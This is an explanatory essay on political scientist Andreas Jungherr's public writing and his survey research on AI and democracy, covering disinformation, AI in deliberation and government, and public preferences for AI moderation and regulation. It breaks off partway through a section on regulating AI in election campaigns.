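# Andreas Jungherr's Substack essays on AI, democracy and technology governance

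## What is Jungherr's newsletter, and what else does he write for the public?

Andreas Jungherr is a political scientist at the University of Bamberg in Germany who studies how digital media and artificial intelligence (AI) change politics. He holds the university's Chair of Political Science, especially Digital Transformation. Since May 2025 he has sat on the board of directors of bidt, the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, which is part of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences. Alongside his academic papers, he writes and speaks for general audiences, mostly about election campaigns, disinformation, public attitudes to AI and the regulation of technology.

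Jungherr trained in several fields. According to his University of Bamberg staff page, *Prof. Dr. Andreas Jungherr*, his first post was as a research assistant in political sociology at Bamberg (2009–14), where he took his doctorate in 2014. He then worked in political psychology at Mannheim, social science data collection at Konstanz and communication science at Jena, with a visiting professorship in Zurich in between, before returning to Bamberg for the chair. bidt's *Portrait*, an interview profile, traces his interest in digital media to his master's thesis at the end of the 2000s, when he began experimenting with analyses of Twitter.

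He has written or co-written four books, all about digital media and politics. *Das Internet in Wahlkämpfen* (2013, with Harald Schoen) covers the internet in election campaigns, and *Analyzing Political Communication with Digital Trace Data* (2015) examines what social scientists can learn from Twitter messages. *Retooling Politics* (2020, with Gonzalo Rivero and Daniel Gayo-Avello) is a general account of digital media and democracy. In *Digital Transformations of the Public Arena* (2022), Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder use "public arena" for the connected media spaces where political discussion takes place. He is also writing a book for Cambridge University Press on the governance and societal impact of AI, according to *Can Democracy Keep Up with AI?*, AmerikaHaus NRW's announcement of an online discussion on 20 October 2026.

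In the bidt interview, Jungherr described two mistakes he tries to avoid. One is to look only at a campaign's digital tools. Researchers who do this tend to overestimate the tools' effect on voters, because they assume the effect and forget how much people's psychology and social surroundings slow persuasion. The other is to look only at measured effects. Researchers who do this find small effects and can miss that parties, journalists and news audiences now work differently. His current projects address the second mistake as much as the first. One at bidt examines how parties learn to use generative AI and share that knowledge internally. Another, led by Florian Töpfl of the University of Passau, tests whether AI models from authoritarian states reproduce their regimes' narratives.

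### The newsletter

Jungherr's Substack newsletter is the least documented of his outlets. Searches for his name and likely subjects found no posts from it, so its title, starting date, language and frequency remain unconfirmed. His staff page does not mention a newsletter, and his Bluesky posts from February to November 2025 do not link to Substack.

His publication list, the University of Bamberg's *Publications*, has no entry for a newsletter either, but that is weak evidence that he doesn't have one. The list is thorough for his early years, including blog posts about campaigning and an essay-competition entry from 2006. But its section for non-academic writing stops in 2021, and it omits an article on AI and democracy that he wrote for a Bavarian civic-education journal in 2023, so a newsletter begun in the last few years could easily be missing. His other work for general readers consists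 of a podcast, a run of German articles, interviews and talks, and the Bluesky threads.

### The podcast and the German articles

Jungherr's podcast, *Tech and Politics*, is the most systematic of these. He released 35 entries between 12 April 2022 and 23 January 2024. One is a three-minute trailer and one a conference keynote in German; the rest are lectures in English of 18 to 35 minutes. In the summary of the first lecture, he offers listeners the best available evidence on current controversies and an account of how researchers produce it. The series therefore includes a good deal about research methods. Early episodes explain computational social science, which studies social behaviour with computational methods, and one discusses three recent studies that analyse large amounts of text. Later episodes cover data and algorithms in campaigns and journalism, digital challenges to parties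 and other institutions, and the public arena.

He recorded the lectures on AI and democracy twice. The first four date from May 2022 and use voice assistants, automation at work, policing and credit decisions as examples. In January 2024 he published four new versions, each with "once more" in the title. He wrote in the summary that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) had by then come to dominate how the public imagined AI.

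Between the two recordings, Jungherr developed the subject into a journal article, "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy: A Conceptual Framework", published in *Social Media + Society* in July 2023. A German version for non-specialists, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie* (Jungherr 2023), appeared the same year in *Einsichten und Perspektiven*, a Bavarian journal of politics and history. The German version is seven pages long, compared with fourteen for the academic article, which it cites in its first footnote. It opens with a sentence on how the success of AI has sharpened awareness of its economic, social and political effects, and the January 2024 podcast summary opens with the same sentence in English. At least on this subject, the popular versions seem to condense the academic argument.

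Jungherr has also written other pieces for civic education. A 2021 article in the same journal explained what digital media mean for politics. "Wahlkampf digital" ("Digital campaigning") appeared in February 2025, the month of a German federal election, in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a magazine of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. It covers how parties use digital media to reach the public and organise their supporters, and AI's growing role in campaigns.

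His newspaper and blog pieces are older and more combative. In 2010 he and two colleagues used a German political science blog to dispute the idea that Twitter messages could forecast elections. They pointed out that a count of party mentions would have put the tiny Pirate Party close to winning the German election of 2009. The academic reply to the forecasters appeared in *Social Science Computer Review* in 2012. In 2013, three weeks before the next federal election, he declared in a *Spiegel Online* headline that Twitter does not predict the result. In December 2016 he argued in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the debate about filter bubbles (the idea that algorithms show people only what they already agree with) distracts from the real problems. In each case he challenged a popular belief about the power of a digital technology, and he later approached disinformation and AI the same way.

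Jungherr's early public writing was about Twitter. In 2009 he wrote a guide to it for activists and co-wrote testimony for a hearing of the US Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitors human rights, under the title "Twitter against Tyrants".

### Interviews and talks

In interviews, Jungherr comments on events and gives his bluntest judgements. During the German campaign of February 2025 he spoke to the broadcasters NDR Kultur, Bayern 2 and ntv about digital campaigning, and the day after the vote he commented on the result for Bayerischer Rundfunk. The ntv interview was headlined with his remark that compulsory labels for AI content lead onto thin ice. In March the political science website Portal für Politikwissenschaft headlined an interview with his statement that warnings about disinformation as a great danger to democracy are exaggerated. Such headlines omit most of his qualifications,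 so the full interviews are a better guide to his views.

Some of those are calmer in tone. In an undated interview with ZVKI, a German centre for trustworthy AI, he said that people stop discussing AI models once the novelty wears off, as happened with the AI in search engines.

He also appears on stage with other researchers. In May 2025 he spoke with Josephine Schmitt and Miriam Milzner about myths and fears surrounding disinformation at re:publica, a Berlin festival on digital society. Schmitt and Milzner turned the talk into a blog post, *Real danger or moral panic?*, which warns that premature alarm can itself damage trust. Jungherr did not co-write the post, so it is better evidence of whom he appears with in this debate than of his own wording. The AmerikaHaus discussion in October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, paired him with Nathan Sanders, co-author of *Rewiring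 Democracy*.

### The Bluesky threads

Of everything he writes in public, the Bluesky threads come closest to a research newsletter. A thread is a chain of short posts. Jungherr typically opens with a question, links the paper and then sets out the findings in numbered steps. In 2025 he announced five pieces of his own research in this way:

| First thread | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Working paper | AI in democratic deliberation |
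| 7 May | Working paper | What Germans and Americans want from AI moderation |
| 4 June | Preprint | The state of research on political disinformation |
| 8 July | Working paper | How people feel about governments using AI |
| 6 October | Journal article | Support for regulating AI in campaigns, in the US and Taiwan |

Most of these first threads concern working papers, so followers often hear of a result months before a journal publishes it. For example, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany between 11 and 18 February for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. Adrian Rauchfleisch, a communication researcher at National Taiwan University, is Jungherr's most frequent co-author on AI. The first thread, in German, came about three weeks after the survey closed, and an English one followed on 31 March. Jungherr posted a third on 29 September, after *Government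 Information Quarterly* had published the article. He also briefly described the main result in the bidt interview, saying that people become less willing to take part in a discussion when AI is involved, even in a modest role.

He also comments on other people's work on Bluesky. In July 2025 he recommended an essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay on generative AI and elections as an "excellent corrective account" to the stories of "AI-panic merchants". He uses a milder version of this tone on the University of Bamberg's website. In one notice there, under *Neueste Publikationen*, he introduces his 2024 article on regulating disinformation by asking what we need to know before we "boldly venture forth and solve the problem".

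### Terms that his public writing relies on

Deliberation, the subject of the March thread, means organised discussion in which citizens exchange reasons about a political question, as in a citizens' assembly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked respondents how interested they would be in joining such a discussion, and how good they expected it to be, if either humans or AI systems ran it. The "AI penalty" is their term for the drop in willingness or expected quality when AI runs the discussion. The "deliberative divide" in their title is a gap in participation between people who are sceptical of AI and people who are not. The survey recorded stated interest and did not require anyone to take part in a discussion.

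Many of his findings come from survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different information and then compare their answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) is a typical example. In June 2024 the researchers divided 1,985 Americans into four groups of nearly equal size. One group read about campaigns that use AI to deceive voters, another about AI that improves a campaign's internal operations, and a third about AI for contacting voters, while the fourth read nothing. All four groups then answered the same questions, including how much the use of AI in campaigns worried them, whether they thought elections were fair, and whether they would support a moratorium on AI. Because the researchers assigned the texts at random, they can attribute differences between the groups' answers to what each group read.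 But the answers only show how people react shortly after reading a few lines, which may not tell us much about their views a month later. The paper also includes an ordinary survey of 1,199 people and another experiment with 4,451.

This study and the one on deliberation were both preregistered. For the deliberation survey, the researchers filed their design, hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a result that looks good.

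"Disinformation" means false or misleading content spread on purpose. In *Political Disinformation*, Jungherr links the current concern about it to the electoral successes of populist movements since 2016, which many observers attribute to manipulation. He told bidt that disinformation is dangerous when it convinces people on a mass scale of things that are untrue and also against their own interests as they understand them. This is a demanding test, and a false story that only confirms what its readers already believed would not meet it. Much of his disagreement with more worried observers depends on that threshold, and someone who sets it lower could accept most of his evidence and still be alarmed.

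"AI alignment" usually refers to the technical problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Jungherr has used it in roughly that sense, for instance in a December 2023 podcast lecture, where he treats "the alignment problem" as one of the challenges that algorithms pose. In his surveys, the term is more political and refers to the goals that people want set for a model's answers. The May 2025 thread on this work opens with the question of what people want from AI moderation, meaning the rules that shape what a model will and will not produce. The paper's title seems to have shifted toward this political meaning too. The working paper used the phrase "public attitudes on AI alignment", while *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, cites a paper by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch on "the politics of AI alignment" and "expectations for AI moderation".

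## What does he argue that AI does to democracy?

Jungherr argues that AI affects democracy at a few specific points, often indirectly, and that beliefs about its power can matter more than its actual effects. No known newsletter post addresses the question, so the best guide is his *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2023), the journal article on which he based his German piece for non-specialists. It deals with narrow AI, systems that learn from data in one domain to do tasks in that domain. He sets aside artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most intellectual tasks, as largely imaginary.

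Jungherr concludes that AI's direct influence on democracy is limited because politics rarely meets the conditions narrow AI needs to work well. It needs plentiful digital data about what it predicts, a stable link between inputs and outcomes, and a past that is an acceptable guide to the future. He thinks commerce and sports often meet these conditions. In politics, however, many policies exist to break with past discrimination, which a system that learns from old records will tend to continue.

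That conclusion now holds only in part. The language models of 2026 can do many tasks they weren't specifically trained for, so scarce political data limit them less than they limit a system built to predict votes. But these models also learn from past material, so his worry about repeating old patterns still applies.

### Four points of contact

Jungherr sorts AI's effects by level: individuals, groups, the institution of elections, and whole political systems.

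For individuals, Jungherr focuses on self-rule, which depends partly on people being able to make informed political decisions. In the most concrete mechanism he describes, a search engine that answers questions with generated text sends fewer readers to the sites that reported the facts. Small and medium-sized outlets without a loyal audience lose income first, and some may cut their political coverage or close. Political outsiders would suffer most, because they depend on smaller outlets for attention. Well-known news brands might gain readers who want reliable information, but Jungherr expects these readers to be mainly well-off and politically engaged. In countries without strong public broadcasters, such as the US, access to good information would then increasingly depend on being able to pay.

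He is less worried about filter bubbles. The studies he cites suggest that people may encounter more opposing views online than elsewhere, although this can make partisans more aware of conflict. He sees a subtler risk to self-rule in experts' use of AI. If AI-supported models seem to predict how a society will respond to a policy, the debate can shift from whether citizens are able to decide for themselves to whether they should. This can happen even if the models are inaccurate, because their apparent authority strengthens the experts who use them.

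For groups, the issue is equality. Crime records over-represent marginalised groups, so systems that learn from them can direct more policing and harsher sentences at the same people. Because many US states withhold the vote from people convicted of felonies, biased policing could, over time, change who is allowed to vote. A system that summarises public opinion may also overlook groups that are missing from its data. Jungherr includes the labour market under equality too. Firms that replace workers with AI weaken those workers' bargaining power and, with it, their political influence. In ageing societies, though, automation could free scarce workers for jobs that machines cannot do.

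Jungherr departs furthest from popular fears when he writes about elections. Following the political scientist Adam Przeworski, he treats democracy as "organized uncertainty", in which the losing side accepts defeat because it has a real chance of winning next time. A party that could reliably predict and steer votes would destroy that uncertainty, but Jungherr doubts that AI can give a party this ability. People vote rarely, their choices are mostly hidden from modellers, and those with little interest in politics are especially hard to predict. Campaigns can estimate who is likely to turn out or donate, but rivals soon copy whatever works.

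His example is Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that claimed it could sway voters with targeted Facebook content. He finds little sign that its psychological targeting had sizeable effects on the Brexit vote or the 2016 US election. Many people still believed it worked, and he thinks such beliefs can give losing candidates a pretext for rejecting a result.

The last level is competition between democracies and autocracies. Democracies have traditionally been better at learning about their societies, because free speech, a free press and elections reveal problems. Autocratic governments suppress this information and often do not know what citizens want or what local officials are doing. AI combined with large-scale data collection could give them another way to find out. Jungherr points to China, which uses both for social planning and control, including in its Social Credit System.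 If this improved public services, support for autocracy might grow.

This is the most speculative of the four arguments, and he says it depends on autocracies being better placed to use AI. His own conditions for successful AI suggest one reason to doubt that they are. Citizens who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a model that learns from their behaviour may infer the wrong opinions.

### AI and the public arena

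A month before that article, Jungherr and Schroeder (2023) examined the media side of the problem in more detail in *Artificial intelligence and the public arena*. They argue that the public arena has two functions. It makes society visible to itself, so that citizens can watch politicians, politicians can see what citizens care about, and citizens can find one another. It also provides spaces for debate, including separate ones where minorities and challengers can organise.

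Their central claim is that AI pulls public debate toward the average. They illustrate this with the ranking of Twitter messages. A programmer can write a fixed rule, such as counting a reply as four times as important as a retweet, or a system can learn from past data which messages users treated as relevant. The second method favours messages that resemble earlier successes. Something similar happens when a language model translates a text. It handles a standard news item well, but with an eccentric opinion piece or a culturally coded complaint it may fall back on common phrasing and lose what made the original meaningful.

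This would make unusual positions harder to find across recommendation, moderation and search. A filter trained to remove violent images might also remove footage of state brutality. Newcomers would find it harder to build an audience because platforms increasingly recommend individual pieces of content and give less weight to the accounts people follow.

Jungherr and Schroeder therefore expect AI to strengthen gatekeepers, whereas many other observers fear fragmentation. Automated systems help gatekeepers directly by hiding challenging voices. Audiences may also turn to vetted sources once open platforms fill with unreliable material, but only if they believe those sources are free of AI's errors.

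In response, they want "assessability", which means that outsiders can examine how these systems work and what effects they have. Publishing technical documents is only part of this, because regulators, journalists and academics also need the skills to ask the right questions. Effects are especially hard to check because nobody has a record of what public debate would have looked like without AI, so a gradual shift could pass unnoticed. They are also concerned about AI companies' own safety filters, which are often well intentioned but can set limits on political speech without democratic oversight.

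The article is theoretical and contains no new measurements. The pull toward the average is plausible where training data are thin, and the authors accept that developers can correct for it. How strong the pull is on real platforms remains an empirical question.

### Why he thinks fears of mass deception are exaggerated

In their two 2023 articles, Jungherr and Schroeder expected generative AI to increase the amount of false and misleading content, and they warned that more advanced systems could make disinformation a larger problem. But in spring 2023 they called the fear of bots and deepfakes exaggerated and judged both to be "at best a nuisance at present".

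The reasoning behind this judgement mostly predates generative AI. It begins with his test for dangerous disinformation, which is whether it persuades people against their own interests. This is hard to do because most people pay little attention to political news and rely on mental shortcuts and their social surroundings when they decide how to vote. A false story has to overcome all of this to persuade them, and it changes little if most of its readers already agreed with it.

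Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, cite studies of online audiences which found that few people visit sources suspected of carrying false information, and that such material makes up a very small share of what people consume. They add that earlier research probably overestimated how common false information was on Facebook because of an error in data the company had supplied to researchers.

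They infer from this low reach that disinformation gets to people mainly through media coverage and public debate, and they note that prominent American politicians readily start and reinforce false claims. This matters because it moves responsibility from anonymous online accounts to established politicians and newsrooms. But it also weakens the evidence on reach. If a fake spreads through newspapers and speeches, counting visits to the site where it first appeared will understate its audience.

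Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also restrict the argument to Western democracies. They exclude countries with weak media institutions, such as Myanmar and the Philippines, countries facing long-running foreign influence operations, such as Taiwan, and countries at war, such as Ukraine.

Others share Jungherr's view. Martini and Brodersen (2025), writing in a German series on democracy research, report that scholars question the popular assumption that disinformation explains social division or the success of right-wing populists. *Die Verbreitung von Desinformation*, a Science Media Center briefing for journalists, described a slowly forming scientific consensus, especially on how far disinformation spreads, and said that public debate often ignored it.

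The 2024 elections were a first test of the argument for generative AI. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay Jungherr recommended on Bluesky, and concluded that observers had overestimated AI's influence on results. The large effects many had predicted did not appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. The essay is useful support for Jungherr's argument, but Simon and Altay are not entirely independent of him. Jungherr and Schroeder thanked Simon for feedback on their public arena article, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite earlier work by both Simon and Altay.

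The Brandt School policy analysis *Why the AI Election Panic Is Missing the Real Threat* cites research by Casero-Ripollés and colleagues in which AI-generated content made up 1.1% of verified disinformation in the 2024 European elections. That figure covers only items that somebody checked, and it does not measure how many people saw each one. The analysis also cites a 2019 field experiment in which 17 million online impressions moved a vote share by less than one percentage point. The result fits Jungherr's view of persuasion, but the experiment came before generative AI, and a shift of that size can still decide a close election.

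### Do warnings do harm?

Jungherr also argues that alarm about disinformation has harmful effects of its own. For example, people who have read a warning tend to find information less credible whether or not it is true, so they reject more true reports as well as more false ones. This finding comes from other researchers' experiments, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch summarise. *Disinformation: are we overestimating ourselves?*, an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, cites further studies with the same finding and reports that indiscriminate warnings can also weaken trust in the media.

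This complicates the prediction about gatekeepers. Jungherr and Schroeder expect a flood of unreliable content to drive audiences toward trusted news brands, but those brands may not benefit if warnings about the flood lower trust in news generally.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's own experiment tested other costs, namely what warnings do to people's views of democracy and free speech. On 9 May 2022 they recruited 1,800 US adults through the survey company Prolific and excluded ten who failed an attention check. They divided the rest at random:

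- 604 people read nothing and served as the control group.
- 596 read an alarmist article in the style of ordinary journalism, which cited real studies and real government reactions.
- 590 read a balanced article, which cited the same studies but added others showing that disinformation has limited reach and effects.

Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The control group already rated made-up news a serious problem, with an average of 5.6. The table shows how far each article moved answers relative to the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

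| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat of disinformation | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |

Neither article changed people's willingness to accept election results, their support for open debate or their support for democracy as a system. The alarmist article also did not increase support for exempting politicians and news organisations from fact-checking, although the authors had expected it to.

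The strongest result is that a balanced article made people much less worried. The evidence that alarm does harm is weaker. Both harmful effects are small, and their confidence intervals only just exclude zero. With seven outcomes tested, one or both could be due to chance. The paper says that the effect on satisfaction needs further checking.

The balanced article reduced fear of disinformation by 0.81 points but did not change support for restricting speech. If that fear makes people want restrictions, support should have fallen too. Perhaps attitudes to regulation respond to alarm but not to reassurance, or perhaps something in the alarmist article other than the perceived threat changed them. The results are consistent with both explanations.

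Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that these small effects should build up because people constantly encounter such warnings. They cite a US panel study in which people who thought they saw more misinformation later became more cynical about politics. But their own experiment measured only the effect of reading a warning once, and repeated warnings might just as easily have less effect over time.

They warn that people who think their opponents have been manipulated may see no reason to listen to them or accept losing to them, and that frightened citizens may accept controls on speech that a government could abuse. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an article on a Slovak deepfake case, takes the second point from earlier work by Jungherr and Schroeder. It adds that policymakers and technology companies must still do more against misinformation, so concern about speech controls is compatible with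 calling for more action.

### Objections and newer evidence

In the most substantial challenge, *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) look beyond the 2024 elections and predict three longer-term risks. Efforts to replace political communication with AI may erode representation. AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the facade of democracy remains. The economics of media and technology may starve the remaining sources of trustworthy information.

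Jungherr could accept much of this. His 2023 article covers both the power of AI companies and news outlets' loss of income, so they differ mainly in tone on these points. The essay is more of a problem for his focus on persuasion, because it includes a harm that a test based on mass persuasion would miss. In *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia*, the Portuguese translation, Jackson and Woolley (2026) mention that in 2024 intimate images of women candidates were made or shared without their consent. Such images can hurt a candidate, and perhaps discourage others from standing, even if no voter believes them.

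Newer research also challenges the claim that persuasion is hard. In July 2026, ntv reported in *KI überzeugt bei Debatten mehr als echte Politiker* on a study in which language models imitated politicians' statements and came across as more convincing than the politicians themselves. The researchers warned that AI could make political debates easy to manipulate. Jungherr had already cited early evidence in 2023 that messages written by language models can persuade people, so the finding does not contradict him outright. Sounding convincing is also a weaker outcome than changing someone's vote. Still, his position now depends more on the limited reach of such messages and on people's resistance to political messages of any kind.

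Recent German campaigns raise a different difficulty. Before the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026) described a YouTube video in which a deepfake newsreader made the invented claim that the established parties could manipulate postal votes to cheat the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) of victory. The newspaper called it one of many such videos. A video like this can give people who already support the AfD a reason to reject a defeat, even if it wins over no one else. Jungherr describes this danger in his discussion of organised uncertainty. He attributes it mainly to exaggerated talk about AI, but here AI-generated content could produce it directly.

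His claim that campaign advantages are short-lived may also need qualifying, because it assumes that rivals will copy a successful technique. *Rechte KI-generierte Inhalte in Politik und Wahlkampf*, a September 2026 notice from ZeMKI, a media research centre in Bremen, quoted the communication researcher Stephanie Geise as saying that parties on the far right have fewer scruples about ethically questionable methods. The notice also pointed to a newspaper report on how the AfD benefits from other parties' fairness. If competitors hold back on principle, an advantage can last even when everyone has access to the same tools. Geise's remark does not address how many votes such an advantage is worth.

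## What do his surveys find, and how does he summarise them?

Jungherr's surveys find that many people dislike AI in politics, but how strongly they react depends on the task and how the researchers describe it. Most of this evidence comes from four studies published in 2025. Two are experiments, on AI in deliberation and in government, and two are ordinary surveys about the rules people want for AI. All four measure opinions about AI, so they are mainly relevant to his claim that beliefs about the technology have political effects of their own. Jungherr also posted Bluesky threads on the four studies, which let readers compare his public wording with the papers.

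### How large is the AI penalty?

For the deliberation study, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described twelve tasks involved in running a discussion and wrote two versions of each, one with AI doing the work and one with humans. Each of the 1,850 German respondents read six descriptions drawn at random, three about AI and three about humans. One respondent might read that AI tools can summarise contributions to give participants an overview, while another might read the same about human moderators. Other tasks included choosing a balanced set of participants, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating.

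After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also said how much they agreed with five statements about its quality, such as that the process was fair, that they trusted it, and that it made it hard for people like them to be heard. The researchers reversed the answers to negative statements and averaged all five into a quality score.

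Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the study collected 11,100 ratings and the margins of error are a few hundredths of a point. But they are small compared with how much the ratings varied, at about 15% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) for interest and about 22% for quality. Because everyone saw both kinds of description, some respondents may have noticed the comparison and exaggerated their preference for humans.

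The penalty also differed between tasks. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises contributions, highlights or maps arguments, or aggregates opinions, the tasks that deliberation researchers consider most promising for AI. Respondents rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking. This surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who considered AI less suited to checking facts than to processing arguments. They had not preregistered the comparison between tasks, so it is more a lead for further research than a firm result.

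Jungherr told bidt that people become less willing to take part when AI has even a modest role. This remark is right about the direction of the effect but omits how small it is, and the fact-checking result suggests that some modest roles may cause no drop at all. When the journal article came out in September 2025, Jungherr opened his thread by asking what impact AI has on democratic deliberation. The study could not answer a question that broad because none of the respondents deliberated.

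### Who is on each side of the deliberative divide?

The penalty was larger for people who saw AI as risky. It was smaller for people who saw benefits in AI, used it often or attributed human qualities to it, such as a sense of humour or the capacity for consciousness. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

The last column below shows how unusual each attitude would have to be for the penalty on interest to disappear, assuming that the person is average in every other respect. Each figure is the average penalty divided by the effect of that attitude, and is approximate because the published estimates are rounded.

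| Attitude (1–7 scale) | Average score | Change in the AI–human gap per extra point | Score at which the penalty disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky for society | 4.6 | −0.13 | 2.3 or lower |
| AI can have human qualities | 3.2 | +0.10 | 6.2 or higher |
| AI benefits society | 3.8 | +0.07 | none on the scale |
| Frequency of AI use | 2.7 | +0.03 | none on the scale |

These figures look more like a gradual range of reactions than the two camps that the word "divide" suggests. The average respondent is slightly put off by AI, strong sceptics are put off more, and only people with unusually favourable views are not put off at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that people who see great benefits in AI are keener on AI-run than on human-run discussions. According to their own estimates, though, these people would also need other favourable attitudes to have that preference, as they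 often may in practice.

They also argue that this gap does not follow familiar inequalities in political participation, such as those based on education. Income and education did not predict interest in taking part, whoever ran the discussion, but political interest and enjoyment of demanding thinking did. However, they acknowledge that they do not know how attitudes to AI are distributed across society. If scepticism is concentrated among people who already take part less, AI would widen the existing gap in participation.

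The paper's title makes a firmer claim about the divide than its abstract does. In the abstract, AI is "potentially" introducing a divide. The title refers to the divide's "emergence", so readers who see only the title in a Bluesky link get the strongest version of the claim.

### Why did efficiency raise trust but reduce the sense of control?

People can decline an invitation to a discussion, but they can't decline to deal with the tax office. For Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the question was therefore how people feel when the state hands its work to AI. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific. Each person read three short texts, on tax returns, welfare applications and risk assessments for bail. For each subject, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions:

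- **Human:** officials do most of the work by hand, slowly and with occasional mistakes.
- **Efficiency:** AI does the work faster and more cheaply.
- **Dependency:** AI brings the same benefits, but the state has lost the staff and knowledge to manage without it.
- **Contestability:** AI brings the same benefits, but citizens struggle to get a human to review a decision.
- **Assessability:** AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can find out how it decides.

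Compared with the human version, the efficiency version raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased the feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points.

These results are compatible because people can expect better results from government and still feel that they have less say. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and a text about faster tax refunds gives people a direct reason to say yes. The control questions were whether the country is losing control over important government decisions, and whether "anonymous forces" decide things that affect the respondent's life. A machine that checks every tax return can seem like such a force even when it works well.

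Wuttke and colleagues explain this with principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. A principal wants a capable agent, but an agent that knows much more than the principal is hard to check or overrule. Here, citizens are the ultimate principal and AI is an unusually opaque agent. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly for the efficiency text. Their pre-test with 301 people showed that the three warning texts created the intended worries, for instance that the government could no longer function without AI. They report no similar check on why efficiency alone made people feel less in control.

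The warning texts had much larger effects. On a seven-point scale, the feeling of lost control was 4.14 for the human version and between 5.36 and 5.43 for the warning texts. Trust was lower than with the human version, even though the warning texts described the same benefits as the efficiency text. After reading them, between 65.6% and 70.5% of respondents wanted the state to use less AI. The authors call the danger "failure by success" because early gains make AI popular with governments and citizens, and wider use then exposes problems that reduce the state's legitimacy.

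Two features of the texts limit what these results show. The human version describes a slow service and the efficiency version a fast one, so the gain in trust may be a reaction to speed rather than to AI. A text about a well-staffed human office that paid refunds just as quickly would have separated the two effects. The warning texts also describe failures that have already happened. In the tax example, the authority is "at the mercy of the AI system" after laying off its specialists, and appeals disappear into a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". People would probably also lose trust in human officials who gave no reasons and could not be overruled, but no version described such officials. The experiment therefore shows that people object to unaccountable government by AI, but not how much of their objection is to AI rather than to the lack of accountability.

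It also cannot show that success leads to failure, because respondents did not experience one before the other. The authors say their texts approximate what people may learn in future, and acknowledge that reactions to real services could differ.

When Jungherr announced the paper in July 2025, he wrote of an "unsettling tension" between higher trust and a weaker sense of control. This is one of his more careful summaries, because he attributes the effects to information about efficiency gains, which the experiment varied, and gives both results equal weight. But in the opening post he features the smaller effects and omits the sharp reaction to the warnings, which the study was mainly designed to test. The researchers had predicted the rise in trust but had made no prediction about how the efficiency text would affect control.

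### What do people want from AI models?

The other two studies are surveys without an experiment. They show which opinions go together, but not what causes them.

In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service. The first three were accurate answers, safeguards against harmful content, and efforts to reduce bias. The fourth was a model that encourages positive values and presents an "aspirational view of society". These are the average ratings from 1 to 7:

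| Feature | Germany | US |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Safety | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| Reducing bias | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Aspirational values | 4.43 | 4.55 |

In both countries, people cared most about accuracy and safety and least about aspirational values. The authors had expected this order because people disagree more about what is fair, or what a better society looks like, than about whether a model should make things up. They write in the abstract that American support was greater for all four features. But the difference for aspirational values is tiny, and it is not statistically significant once they control for age, politics, AI use and other factors.

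Women rated safety about half a point higher than men did, and supporters of the US Democrats and the German Greens rated all four features higher than other people did. The most unexpected result was that people who value free speech highly gave higher ratings to safety and to reducing bias, even though such people often resist moderation in disputes over social media. Perhaps they do not regard a model's output as somebody's speech.

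The authors attribute the gap between the countries to Americans' greater involvement with AI. In their data, 26.8% of Germans had never used AI applications, compared with 10.8% of Americans. But the countries also differ in many other ways. The Americans came from Prolific, whose members regularly take part in online studies, and the Germans from the survey company Bilendi, so some of the gap could reflect who joins each panel. The authors also warn that the gap may shrink as AI use becomes more similar across countries.

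The question is about consumer choice, and someone can look for a service with strong safeguards but still oppose a law that requires them. Respondents also rated each feature separately, so the survey does not show which they would give up when two conflict, for example when an accurate picture of society is not inspiring.

In the opening post of his May 2025 thread, Jungherr kept the paper's focus on AI moderation and named both countries. But he didn't say when the survey was done, so followers could easily mistake 14-month-old answers for current opinion.

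### Who wants AI regulated in election campaigns?

In *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns*, Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke (2025) examine why some people want stricter rules than others. They surveyed 1,200 people in Taiwan in late January 2024, about two weeks after its presidential election, and 1,199 Americans that April, seven months before theirs. Both countries regulate campaigns lightly. Average support for regulating AI in campaigns was 5.09 out of 7 in the US and 4.60 in Taiwan.

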